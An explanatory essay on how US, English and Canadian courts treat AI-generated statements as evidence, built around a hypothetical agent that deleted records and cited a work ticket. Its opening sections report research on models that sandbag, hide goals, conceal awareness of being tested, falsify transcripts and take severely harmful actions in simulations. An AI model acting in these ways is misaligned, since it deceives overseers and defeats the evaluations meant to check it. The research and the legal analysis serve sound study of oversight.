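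Anthropic used a different tool on Mythos 5 that turns the model's activations into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions suggested that it was dealing with something real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not express. But the tool can also produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. A court should not treat such a description as a transcript of the model's thoughts.

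### Testing the checks on known secrets

Researchers test their methods on models whose secrets they have planted or already discovered, because an investigator can't learn how often a check fails by using it on a case where nobody knows the truth. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could talk to the model but could not examine its weights or training data.

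The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a harder test in December 2025. One team trained some models to do badly on purpose and left others alone, and a second team tried ten methods for telling them apart. As *AI Safety at the Frontier* explains, a model that hides its abilities could escape the safety measures that a high score would trigger. The second team could not reliably identify the models trained to do badly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored those models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved the models that had been left alone, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

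Known cases can also show what a search misses. UK AISI tested a monitor for cheating against examples its staff had identified by hand, and says the monitor's counts are therefore minimum figures. The count of 96 falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case should also be read as a minimum, because the AI search that found them missed several others, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

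Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran eight of its released models through it. None attacked. For comparison, it also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks, which attacked in 38% of runs. Without that comparison, the other eight results might have meant only that the simulation could not provoke an attack from any model.

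Planted secrets are an imperfect substitute for secrets a model acquired by itself. A probe can also perform much better in the laboratory than in use. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of deception, nine of the ten scored at least 0.993, far above the standard probe's score on unfamiliar kinds.

For the deleted-records case, the engineer could run test migrations, some with a ticket that authorises deletion and some with a misleading ticket or none. Since the engineer would know what each ticket allowed, the tests would show how often a check misses a false explanation and how often it rejects a true one. Anyone who offers the result of a check as evidence should be able to give both figures.

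### When the model suspects a test

All of these tests are less informative if the model knows it is being tested, because it may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this awareness undermines evaluations as evidence and will become harder to detect as models improve. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

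Suppose an agent reports honestly in 100 test migrations but recognised 80 of them as tests. Only the other 20 show how it reports when it thinks the job is real, and the engineer cannot tell which 20 they are. If the agent never mentions a test, the engineer still cannot conclude that it failed to recognise one. The agent need not be hiding anything, since a model might be able to recognise a test without having considered the question during the task.

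Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic rebuilt parts of its incidents as simulations and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after saying that their surroundings were fake. They were right, so their actions hurt nobody, and it is hard to know what they would have done to a real company. But Mythos 5 said the same thing during the original incident and was wrong. A reviewer should not excuse harmful conduct because the model thought it was in a test, unless there is good reason to believe it can tell tests from real situations.

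The agent may take the engineer's questions for a test, so the work it did before anyone was investigating it is a better source. The engineer can compare the reports the agent wrote after earlier migrations with the database's logs from the same days. The agent may have suspected a test then too, but it had less reason to, and it could not have written those reports to fit its later explanation of the deletion.

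## Meeting the present rules of evidence

Even after an investigator has carefully checked an AI system's statement, a judge has to decide whether a jury may hear it. In US federal courts, this depends on several rules, most of them written with people or simple instruments in mind. A lawyer has to address each rule separately, because a statement that easily passes one can fail another.

### Whether an AI system can testify

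An AI system cannot testify as a witness under the present rules. No federal rule expressly bars machines, but Rule 601 uses the word "person", and a judge who let a machine testify would have no way to apply the oath or the penalty for perjury to it.

An AI system's words therefore reach the jury by other routes, each with its own rules. A lawyer can offer a log as an exhibit, an engineer can testify about what appeared on the screen, or an expert can base an opinion on the system's output. The engineer needs only personal knowledge of what the screen showed, while the expert must show the judge that the method behind the opinion is reliable.

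### Why machine output is usually not hearsay

If an employee had told a colleague "the ticket authorised it", the company could not normally repeat that remark in court to prove the authorisation. It would have to call the employee to testify under oath and answer questions. When a machine makes the same statement, courts usually hold that the hearsay rule does not apply, because Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion and a declarant as the person who made it.

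In the leading case, *United States v. Washington*, three technicians ran a driver's blood through a gas chromatograph, which printed some 20 pages of data. The laboratory's director, who had never seen the blood, used the data to testify that it contained alcohol and the drug PCP. Washington, the driver, argued that the director was passing on hearsay from the technicians. Judge Niemeyer (2007), in a ruling that Roth relies on, rejected this argument because "only a person may be a declarant" and the machine was the sole source of the statement.

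In a later case, border agents arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and he insisted that they had strayed into Mexico. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a digital tack north of the border, labelled with coordinates that one of the agents had recorded. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, Judge Kozinski (2015) explained that a tack placed by hand would be "classic hearsay", but a tack that the program placed from typed coordinates was not hearsay, because the program worked out where it belonged. Nobody at the trial had said how this tack was placed, so the appeal judges typed in the coordinates themselves and got an identical one.

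Judge Michael, who dissented in Washington's case, would have counted the test results as the technicians' statements because the technicians had helped to produce them. Katz Justice's *If humans input data into a machine the confrontation clause is implicated* quotes his rule that computer output counts as a person's statement unless the computer produced it "without any human assistance or input". Under that rule, almost everything a language model writes would be some person's statement, since somebody wrote the prompt. But the map case, where the claim that mattered came from the program even though a person typed the coordinates, shows that most courts do not go so far.

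When a lawyer offers a language model's output as evidence, it is useful to ask who made the particular claim the jury is meant to believe. If a manager tells a model to write that the brakes were sound, the claim is the manager's. If a model summarises a bystander's account of a crash, the account is still the bystander's, though the summary may have added mistakes. If a model reads 10,000 log entries and concludes that a faulty script deleted the records, the conclusion is the model's. One report can contain all three kinds of claim, so the opposing lawyer needs the prompt and the documents supplied with it.

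A federal court in Tennessee applied the rule to an AI-assisted product in *Malia LLC v. State Farm* (July 2025), a policyholder's suit over a rejected insurance claim. State Farm relied on a wind report from a system that combined storm models, AI, radar data and "real-world observations". According to internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, the court treated the report as raw, machine-generated data and held that it was not hearsay, relying on an earlier decision about fax transmission logs. That description fits a fax log much better than the wind report, because a fax log records what a machine did, whereas the report reconstructed a past storm, possibly using observations that people had reported.

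internetcases also considers whether someone could use generative AI to launder hearsay, by feeding in a story and offering the output as the machine's. It expects courts to see through this when the output merely restates what a person put in.

The reasoning in *Washington* also fits language models less well than its result suggests. Judge Niemeyer's second reason for admitting the data was that the machine's output described the present condition of the blood rather than past events, but an agent explaining yesterday's deletion is describing a past event. He also had in mind measurements made by well-accepted scientific techniques, and a model's account of its own motives is not such a measurement. Even so, the wording of Rule 801 is enough to keep most AI output outside the hearsay rule until somebody changes it.

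### Authentication

Lizarraga-Tirado lost partly because his lawyer made the wrong objection. Kozinski accepted that a machine might malfunction or that someone might tamper with it, but said the rules on authentication deal with those dangers. The defence had objected only on hearsay grounds.

Authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it claims it is. Under Rule 901(a), that party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that claim true. An engineer who saw the agent's reply can usually authenticate a copy by testifying that it matches the reply, but this shows only that the agent wrote those words.

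Rule 901(b)(9) is more demanding. It lets a party authenticate the product of a "process or system" by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. For Washington's blood test, it would have required proof that the chromatograph was reliable and correctly calibrated, and that the blood in it was his. Kozinski thought a programmer or a regular user could supply the proof for Google Earth.

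Lawyers seldom use this route. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay published online by the Texas Law Review, found 19 federal opinions between January 2020 and April 1, 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Courts found the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in 12 cases. Thirteen opinions mentioned the simpler alternative of calling a witness who knows what the item is. The count leaves out rulings made without a written opinion, so lawyers may use the rule more often in routine matters than these figures suggest.

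Almost all the cases concerned phones, computers, GPS units and similar electronics. Only one involved AI, which had allegedly been used to decrypt and organise messages from an encrypted platform. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of the messages with a certificate of authenticity. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets wholesale because the certificate did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable.

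Such certificates come under Rule 902, which lists evidence that needs no live witness to authenticate it. Rule 902(13), added in 2017, covers records generated by an electronic system. A qualified person certifies in writing that the system produces an accurate result, and the other side gets notice and a chance to challenge the certification. A vague certificate can fail. In a Mississippi case from the same study, a court held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that produced it. By contrast, the Eighth Circuit allowed evidence from an Apple AirTag hidden in missing mail, even though the witness did not know how the device worked internally.

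The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because it confuses whether an item is genuine with whether the system behind it is accurate. The reporter of the committee that drafts the federal rules agreed that the rule is problematic, but advised against repealing it without further study. The essay's examples support both positions. Courts do confuse the two questions, but without the rule, some digital evidence presented by a non-expert might escape any check on accuracy.

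The safest course for a lawyer with an AI system's log is to use a certificate to support only the record of which commands ran, not any conclusion that a model wrote into the same log. A New York federal court made a similar distinction in *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States* (2021), suggesting that an algorithm's output would need an expert's report but the underlying data would not.

### When an expert relies on AI

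An expert may use facts and calculations that other people or machines have produced. Under Rule 702, the party calling a qualified expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements. This is a higher standard than the one for authentication, where the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the evidence is what the party claims it is.

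Suppose an expert uses an AI system to read a company's logs and then testifies that a faulty script deleted its records.

- **Specialised knowledge that helps the jury.** Jurors can't read thousands of log entries unaided, so an analysis of them probably helps. An expert who only reads out the system's answer adds little.
- **Sufficient facts or data.** The expert must show what the system received. If somebody left out the logs from the database server, a good system could still reach the wrong conclusion.
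- **Reliable principles and methods.** The expert needs test results for this kind of task, ideally on logs where the cause of a deletion was already known. A high score on general benchmarks is not a substitute.
- **Reliable application to the case.** The expert should be able to produce the prompt, the settings and the model version, and explain how they checked the answer.

The best-known ruling on an expert's use of a chatbot comes from a New York state court, which does not use this test. In *Matter of Weber* (October 2024), a beneficiary accused the trustee of a family trust of keeping a property in the Bahamas for too long. The beneficiary's expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what $250,000 would have earned in an index fund instead, and used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check the figures. Ranson could not remember his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it worked. He said that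 experts in his field generally accepted such tools, but could not cite a publication to support this.

Judge Schopf asked Copilot a similar question on three court computers and got answers of $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. He said the variation called Copilot's reliability into question. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that it should go through a hearing under *Frye*, New York's test of general acceptance.

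The three answers differ by only about 0.3%, so the variation was a minor problem for an estimate of damages. Three identical answers could also have been wrong. A better test would have been to calculate the correct figure from the fund's published returns and compare Copilot's answers with it. The judge also asked Copilot whether it was accurate, and treated its advice to consult experts as a sign that its developers recognised the need for supervision. They may have, but a chatbot's statement about its own reliability is another self-report. The stronger ground for the ruling was that Ranson could not say what he had asked Copilot, so nobody could repeat or check his work.

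*Weber* is also a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the judge had found no breach of duty and so did not need to calculate damages. He had already rejected Ranson's figures for other reasons, including a start date more than three years too early. He contrasted the case with *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which New York's highest court accepted AI-assisted DNA software after a full hearing on its mathematics and the published research.

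The prompts did survive in a Texas lawsuit over a 2020 explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, which killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes. Residents claimed that the manufacturer 3M had not properly serviced the factory's gas detectors. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reports that 3M's expert had asked ChatGPT to help create "an exceptional expert witness report" that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion". According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, the plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80% of the report.

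The percentage matters less than the prompt, because an expert could dictate an honest analysis and let a model write every sentence. But this prompt told the model what to conclude, so the model's agreement was no evidence that the conclusion was right. Under Rule 702, a judge would have to ask whether the expert had reached the opinion by a reliable method before asking the model to defend it. Koebler notes that the case shows the other side can sometimes obtain such prompts. Lawyers should ask for them, and experts should always save them.

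NCSC's *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence*, a bench card (a short courtroom guide) for state judges, suggests what to ask before admitting evidence openly produced with AI. No comparable federal reliability test is in force for AI output offered without an expert, and proposed Rule 707 is meant to fill that gap.

### The right to confront a machine

In a criminal trial, the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause gives defendants the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against" them. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors cannot use an absent person's testimonial statement for its truth unless that person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. Broadly, a statement is testimonial if its main purpose was to provide evidence for a prosecution. A judge's belief that the statement is reliable does not excuse prosecutors from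 producing the witness.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court closed a way around this rule. Elizabeth Rast, a laboratory analyst, had tested suspected drugs seized from Jason Smith but left the laboratory before his trial. Prosecutors called another analyst, Greggory Longoni, who had done none of the tests. He relayed Rast's written account of her work and then gave his "independent opinion" that the items were illegal drugs. Arizona argued that Rast's statements were admitted only to explain Longoni's opinion. The Court rejected this argument because the statements supported his opinion only if they were true. Longoni had become Rast's "mouthpiece", and Smith had no chance to question her.

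The Court did not decide whether Rast's records were testimonial. It noted that laboratory records written for accreditation or internal quality control, or as an analyst's reminders, would not be testimonial. It also said that a substitute expert may, for example, explain the laboratory's usual procedures or answer a hypothetical question whose assumptions prosecutors prove separately.

*Smith* concerned a human analyst, so it does not by itself bar an expert from relaying an AI system's output. Lower courts have held that machines are not witnesses. The Seventh Circuit, for example, said of the instruments that had tested suspected cocaine that a machine is not a "witness against" anyone. *Smith* still matters when AI output contains a person's claims. If a laboratory had a language model summarise Rast's notes and Longoni read the summary aloud, the claims about which tests she ran would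 still be Rast's, and Smith should still have the right to question her.

Critics argue that the present rule leaves defendants without protection against machines that are often wrong. *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* (Welton, 2024) describes the trial of Angelo Weeden, whom prosecutors accused of firing a gun twice. They relied on a report from ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunshots by sound. A Pennsylvania appeals court said that nobody could cross-examine the report's author because a computer had generated it. Yet one Massachusetts police station had reported that ShotSpotter worked less than half the time, and the company's employees routinely changed results when police asked them to. A lawyer could have asked a human witness about both. The court also rejected Weeden's claim on the separate ground that the report's main purpose was not to support a prosecution.

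Besides cross-examination, Welton considers tests that would suit machines: reading the source code, obtaining error rates and other records, questioning operators and programmers, and experimenting with the system. The right choice depends on the technology. Reading the source code could have helped with PopStats, a DNA program. In 2015 the FBI found an error in it that had been there since 1999 and implicated thousands of cases. Source code would have helped Weeden less, because ShotSpotter uses machine learning and its programmers did not write out all the rules it follows.

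A defendant facing a language model's statement would gain most from the full transcript, the model version's record on cases with known answers, and a chance to rerun that version with one fact changed. These would expose more than questioning the model in the courtroom, though they would not reproduce cross-examination in front of a jury. Courts have mostly refused to recognise a constitutional right to such material, and New York's highest court rejected a claim to source code in *Wakefield*. Defence lawyers therefore have to seek the material through ordinary disclosure rules.

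The Confrontation Clause does not apply to civil cases, but each side in a civil case can use pre-trial discovery to demand documents and question witnesses, and can require a company to name someone to testify for it. That person must learn what the company knows or can reasonably find out, which makes it harder for the company to answer every question by pointing to its software.

### Whether the company's agent speaks for the company

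Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party cannot use the hearsay rule to keep out a statement that it made, adopted or authorised someone to make. The same applies to statements by the party's "agent or employee" on matters within the scope of their work. If a delivery driver tells a customer "I forgot to lock the van", the customer can use that statement as evidence against the delivery company.

A software agent is probably not an agent in this sense. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court could extend the rule to software only by departing from that understanding, and the rule's provision on authorised statements also refers to a "person".

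The customer rarely needs the extension. If a judge treats the agent's reply as a machine's statement, it is not hearsay. If the judge decides that the reply repeats what the company's staff told the agent to say, it is admissible as the company's own statement. The harder case is a reply that repeats an outsider's words, such as a false claim that a hacker planted in a web page. The company did not make that claim, and it did not adopt the claim just by using a tool that copied it.

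A company can also adopt a model's statement after the event, for example when a manager sends a customer the agent's explanation as the company's answer to a complaint. The jury may then hear the explanation as evidence against the company, but the company is not bound by it and can still argue at trial that it was wrong.

Courts may hold companies liable for what their systems say without settling these questions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The passenger's complaint was that the chatbot's words were false, so he was not offering them as true, and the hearsay problem would not have arisen in an American court either.

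### England's presumption and the Post Office

From 1984, English law required anyone offering a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then returned to an older presumption, developed for mechanical devices, that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

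The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, a branch accounting system built by Fujitsu. Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office blamed the people who ran the branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting, and some went to prison. The Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption, but needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon before her 2010 trial. She did not get what she needed, and the court sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

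In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. The presumption let prosecutors start from the computer's figures and left defendants to challenge them, but it was not the only cause of these injustices, since the Post Office also withheld evidence it had a duty to disclose.

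Reform has been slower than the quashing of convictions. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software-generated evidence. A call for evidence does not change the law, so a lawyer with an English case would need to check whether legislation has followed.

The presumption that a computer was working properly is poorly suited to language models. A till that adds up the wrong total is faulty, but a model that invents a work ticket may be running exactly as its developer built it. Proof that the model was working properly would therefore be almost no evidence that the ticket existed.

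### Canada's guidance to judges

On October 20, 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, released guidance on digital evidence (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidance is not binding and is meant to help judges apply their existing rules. It sorts AI evidence into three groups, each with its own main concern, as the criminal defence lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*.

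| Kind of evidence | Example | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | An expert says that AI software helped with the analysis | Reliability |
| Unacknowledged | Someone presents a fabricated video as genuine | Authenticity |
| Indirect | A witness used AI to draft a sworn statement | Accountability |

For acknowledged evidence, judges should ask whether experts in the field accept the tool, whether anyone can explain and test its method, and whether its error rates are known. Ranson could not have met this standard. For indirect evidence, the statement belongs to the person who adopts it. That person should be able to give the factual basis for every sentence and distinguish what they know from what the software wrote, which may be hard for a manager who signs an agent's account of an incident.

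The guidance avoids the confusion in Rule 901(b)(9) by telling judges to treat authenticity, reliability and weight as separate questions. It also warns that logs and metadata can show that nobody changed a file after it was saved, but not that its contents were true. Judges should ask who is vouching for the evidence and listen for careful phrases such as "I have no reason to doubt it", which may mean that nobody is vouching for it.

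Lee describes a warning about parties who dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. A party that challenges a file's authenticity needs evidence, such as missing originals or gaps in the file's history.

Ontario is drafting civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. At the start of November, Wilbur (2026) wrote in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text was expected that month.

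### The deleted-records statement at each hurdle

Suppose the customer has sued in a US federal court, and the company wants the jury to hear its agent's reply that a work ticket authorised the deletion. The agent cannot take the stand, so the company calls the engineer who questioned it. She can testify about what she asked and what the agent wrote, but not about why the agent made the deletion.

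The customer's lawyer objects that the reply is hearsay. If an employee had said the same thing, the objection would probably succeed, because a company cannot use the rule on opposing parties' statements to introduce its own side's excuses. Since a machine wrote the reply, the objection will probably fail. The company can therefore introduce an untested excuse from its software more easily than the same excuse from its staff, which is hard to defend on any view of the hearsay rule's purpose.

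The lawyer should then look for human claims inside the reply. If the engineer's prompt said "Confirm that the ticket authorised this", the reply may be little more than her own claim in the agent's words. An instruction on the ticket, such as "delete these accounts", is not hearsay when the company offers it to show that somebody gave the order, because an order is neither true nor false. But a note on the ticket that "the customer agreed to this" is a claim by whoever wrote it, so the company would need a hearsay exception, such as the one for regular business records.

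The company must next authenticate the transcript. The engineer's testimony, or a certificate under Rule 902(13), should be enough to show that it is a genuine and complete copy. The customer's lawyer can argue that this isn't sufficient, because the company is offering the reply as the product of a system and has to show under Rule 901(b)(9) that the system produces accurate results. If the judge agrees, the company will need evidence of how often the agent's explanations were right in cases where someone knew the real cause, which few companies are likely to have. A judge who requires only proof that the transcript is genuine will find the reply authenticated.

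If the company calls an expert to say that the ticket caused the deletion, Rule 702 applies in full. An expert who relies on the agent's word has no reliable method, since an agent can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision. Rerunning the same version of the agent 100 times with the ticket and 100 times without it would give the expert a method that the other side can examine and repeat. If the company calls no expert, the customer's lawyer can still ask the judge to exclude the reply under Rule 403, arguing that the risk that it will mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

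The customer has no right of confrontation in a civil case, but an employee would have one if prosecutors charged him with destroying the records. If they offered a reply in which the agent named him as the author of the ticket, most courts would say that the agent was not a witness against him. Yet the reply would describe a past event, in answer to an investigator's question, for use at a trial, and those features make a person's statement testimonial. The reply is therefore a better case for extending the right than a blood test or a gunshot report.

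The customer might also want to use the agent's words. Suppose that under further questioning the agent had written, "I had no authorisation and I should have asked." The company would struggle to exclude this as hearsay, whether the judge treats the machine or the company as the speaker. It could still argue to the jury that the admission is unreliable, and support this by showing that the same version of the agent also writes confessions in test migrations where it followed its instructions.

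## Choosing a rule for AI evidence

A police officer could tell a jury that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the culprit, and no American rule of evidence squarely prevents this. Jeffrey Bellin, a Vanderbilt law professor, gives a similar example in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). The officer saw the answer on a screen, so he has personal knowledge of it. ChatGPT is not a person, so most courts would not treat its answer as hearsay. The officer gives no expert opinion of his own, so the Rule 702 test does not clearly apply. If a human analyst had reached the same conclusion, prosecutors would normally have to call the analyst to explain the method and answer questions about it.

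Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, describes a more realistic case in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). In his example, a facial recognition match is presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

Much computer evidence needs no such test. At the committee's meeting in May 2026, the federal public defender Nicole Owens said that a plain copy of a phone's contents, made with the tool Cellebrite, may not need an expert. But if someone feeds that copy into an AI tool to find patterns or infer who is connected to whom, she said, the tool is doing an analyst's work. Roth, who advised the committee, told the same meeting that a judge today could let an ordinary witness present such a conclusion without applying Rule 702.

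The committee has drafted a separate rule, 901(c), for forged audio and video, where the question is whether an item is genuine. The proposals below cover output that everyone agrees came from an AI, and most of their supporters had findings like the facial recognition match in mind. A model's report on its own conduct is a harder case for these proposals.

### Proposed Rule 707 as published

The committee's first answer was a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) quotes the rule's main sentence, which would cover "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that Rule 702 would govern if it came from a witness. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met all four requirements of Rule 702. Another provision exempted "simple scientific instruments".

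The committee reasoned that nobody should be able to avoid the reliability test for experts by replacing the expert with a machine. Under the rule, prosecutors who offered a facial recognition match through a police officer would have to show that the system was accurate on photographs of similar quality and on people like the defendant.

The committee had voted 8–1 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Furman says the committee hoped the comments would help it decide whether courts needed a rule at all, and did not presume that this one would go forward.

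### Objections to the published rule

The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Lawyers were also sceptical at the first of two hearings in January, as Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) reported.

The most common complaint was that "machine-generated" covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the phrase includes a computer printout. Roth had suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That wording would have been better, since a printed email contains no conclusion by the computer. Commenters also found the exemption for simple scientific instruments vague. It is unclear,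 for example, whether a breath tester that runs on complicated software counts as simple.

Others disliked the link to Rule 702. One submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) packet for the January 15 hearing argued that judges should not have to translate the vocabulary of human experts into "the world of machines, models and algorithms". The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, advised keeping the link, because an expert who relies on AI must already satisfy Rule 702. Under a separate standard for machines, courts could apply one test to an output presented by an expert and another to the same output offered without one.

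Some opponents feared that the rule would make matters worse. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule's text would probably encourage lawyers to offer unreliable evidence. A rule that covers AI evidence offered without an expert might suggest to lawyers that they don't need one. Roth replied in a comment letter that "the status quo already allows this". She is right that the rule would not have made anything newly admissible, but a rule can still change lawyers' habits.

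### The May 2026 redraft

The committee considered three new versions in May 2026 and preferred the second. All of them replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and dropped the exemption for simple instruments. The preferred version sets out the four requirements of Rule 702 in full and adds these provisions:

- The party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof.
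- The other side must get reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond.
- The rule does not cover facts that a court can accept without proof, known as judicial notice. The committee's example was a distance from Google Maps.
- Artificial intelligence means a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives that people have set.

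The definition comes from a 2020 Act of Congress and is so broad that a satellite navigation device seems to fit it. The Justice Department told the committee that it uses a different definition and that many technologies common in court combine AI with other software.

Under a draft note on the rule, judges would consider whether the training data represented the relevant population, whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether others could reproduce or audit its output. They would also ask whether independent evaluators and the opposing party had access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find the method unproven. An expert can overcome this by explaining how the system was trained and showing, for example with validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. Without that exception, the rule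 would exclude most of what language models produce.

Furman's committee did not recommend action on the rule. In June, the committee above it, which approves drafts for publication, sent Rule 707 back for more work. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) gives October 15 as the date of a planned discussion of the second version in Boston with technical experts and practising lawyers. The committee approves each meeting's minutes at the next one, so approved minutes from Boston are unlikely before spring 2027. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

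No version of Rule 707 is in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that more than three years would pass before any version could take effect.

### Whether to require an expert every time

The other two versions were stricter. The first always required an expert to prove reliability before the judge could admit the evidence. The third also required an expert at trial, so the opposing lawyer would have someone to cross-examine. Furman acknowledged that this would effectively merge Rule 707 into Rule 702.

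The need for cross-examination is the best argument for the third version. Under the version the committee prefers, an expert might satisfy the judge before trial, and the jury might then see only the machine's output. Roth understood that version to let a party provide its expert's conclusions in a sworn statement. The draft note concedes that the lack of cross-examination is a concern and suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

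The argument against requiring an expert is that one may add little to a good set of tests. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* describes a hypothetical fraud trial in which the defendant offers an AI accounting report to show that the government's theory does not fit the data. If independent researchers had already tested the system thoroughly on similar accounts, an expert might only repeat their results. A strict rule would exclude the report if the defendant could not afford an expert. The preferred version allows an exception in exceptional circumstances, but a cautious judge could easily decide that this case did not qualify.

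Some commenters thought AI might one day be "self-validating", which would make an expert unnecessary. For a language model, this would be acceptable only if other people had checked the validation.

### Rule 707 and the agent's explanation

In the deleted-records case, the company wants the jury to hear its agent's statement that a work ticket authorised the deletion. The statement is plainly the product of artificial intelligence, and the company offers it without an expert. But every version of Rule 707 has a further condition, that Rule 702 would govern the same evidence if a witness testified to it.

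An employee who said "I deleted the records because the ticket told me to" would not need to be an expert, because people can testify about their own reasons. If a judge imagines the employee in the agent's place, Rule 707 does not apply, and the jury hears the excuse without any proof that the agent's explanations are reliable.

A judge could instead imagine a human witness telling the jury why this agent deleted the records. That witness would need specialised knowledge of how the agent works, so Rule 702 would govern the testimony and Rule 707 would cover the same explanation from the agent. This second reading seems better to me. Courts let employees explain themselves because people usually have some direct knowledge of their own reasons, and the experiments on introspective access leave it doubtful whether models do. But neither the redraft nor its note settles the question. Most of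 the note's concerns, such as whether training data represents the relevant population, fit a facial recognition system much better than an agent's explanation of its own actions.

If the rule did apply, the company would have to show how often this version of the agent gives the right reason in similar jobs. Suppose the company ran 200 test migrations in which it controlled the cause of each deletion, and the agent named the right cause in 150 of them. That 25% error rate would probably not satisfy a judge. Even if the rate were much lower, rerunning the agent with and without the ticket would be better evidence of what caused this deletion. Rule 707 would therefore be useful mainly for keeping out untested explanations.

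Under present law, the customer can probably use any admission by the agent. On the broader reading of Rule 707, the customer too would first have to prove that the agent's admissions are reliable, using test results and a model that the company or its supplier controls. The rule is meant to protect people from unreliable machines, but it could protect the company that deployed one. The committee could avoid this by exempting statements offered against the party whose system made them.

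### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Bellin instead proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by artificial intelligence. Hearsay rules already stop most witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Under the proposal, the police officer could no longer tell the jury what ChatGPT had concluded unless an exception applied. In the abstract that Solum reprints, Bellin calls the hearsay framework "surprisingly well-suited" to separating the AI evidence that courts should admit from the rest.

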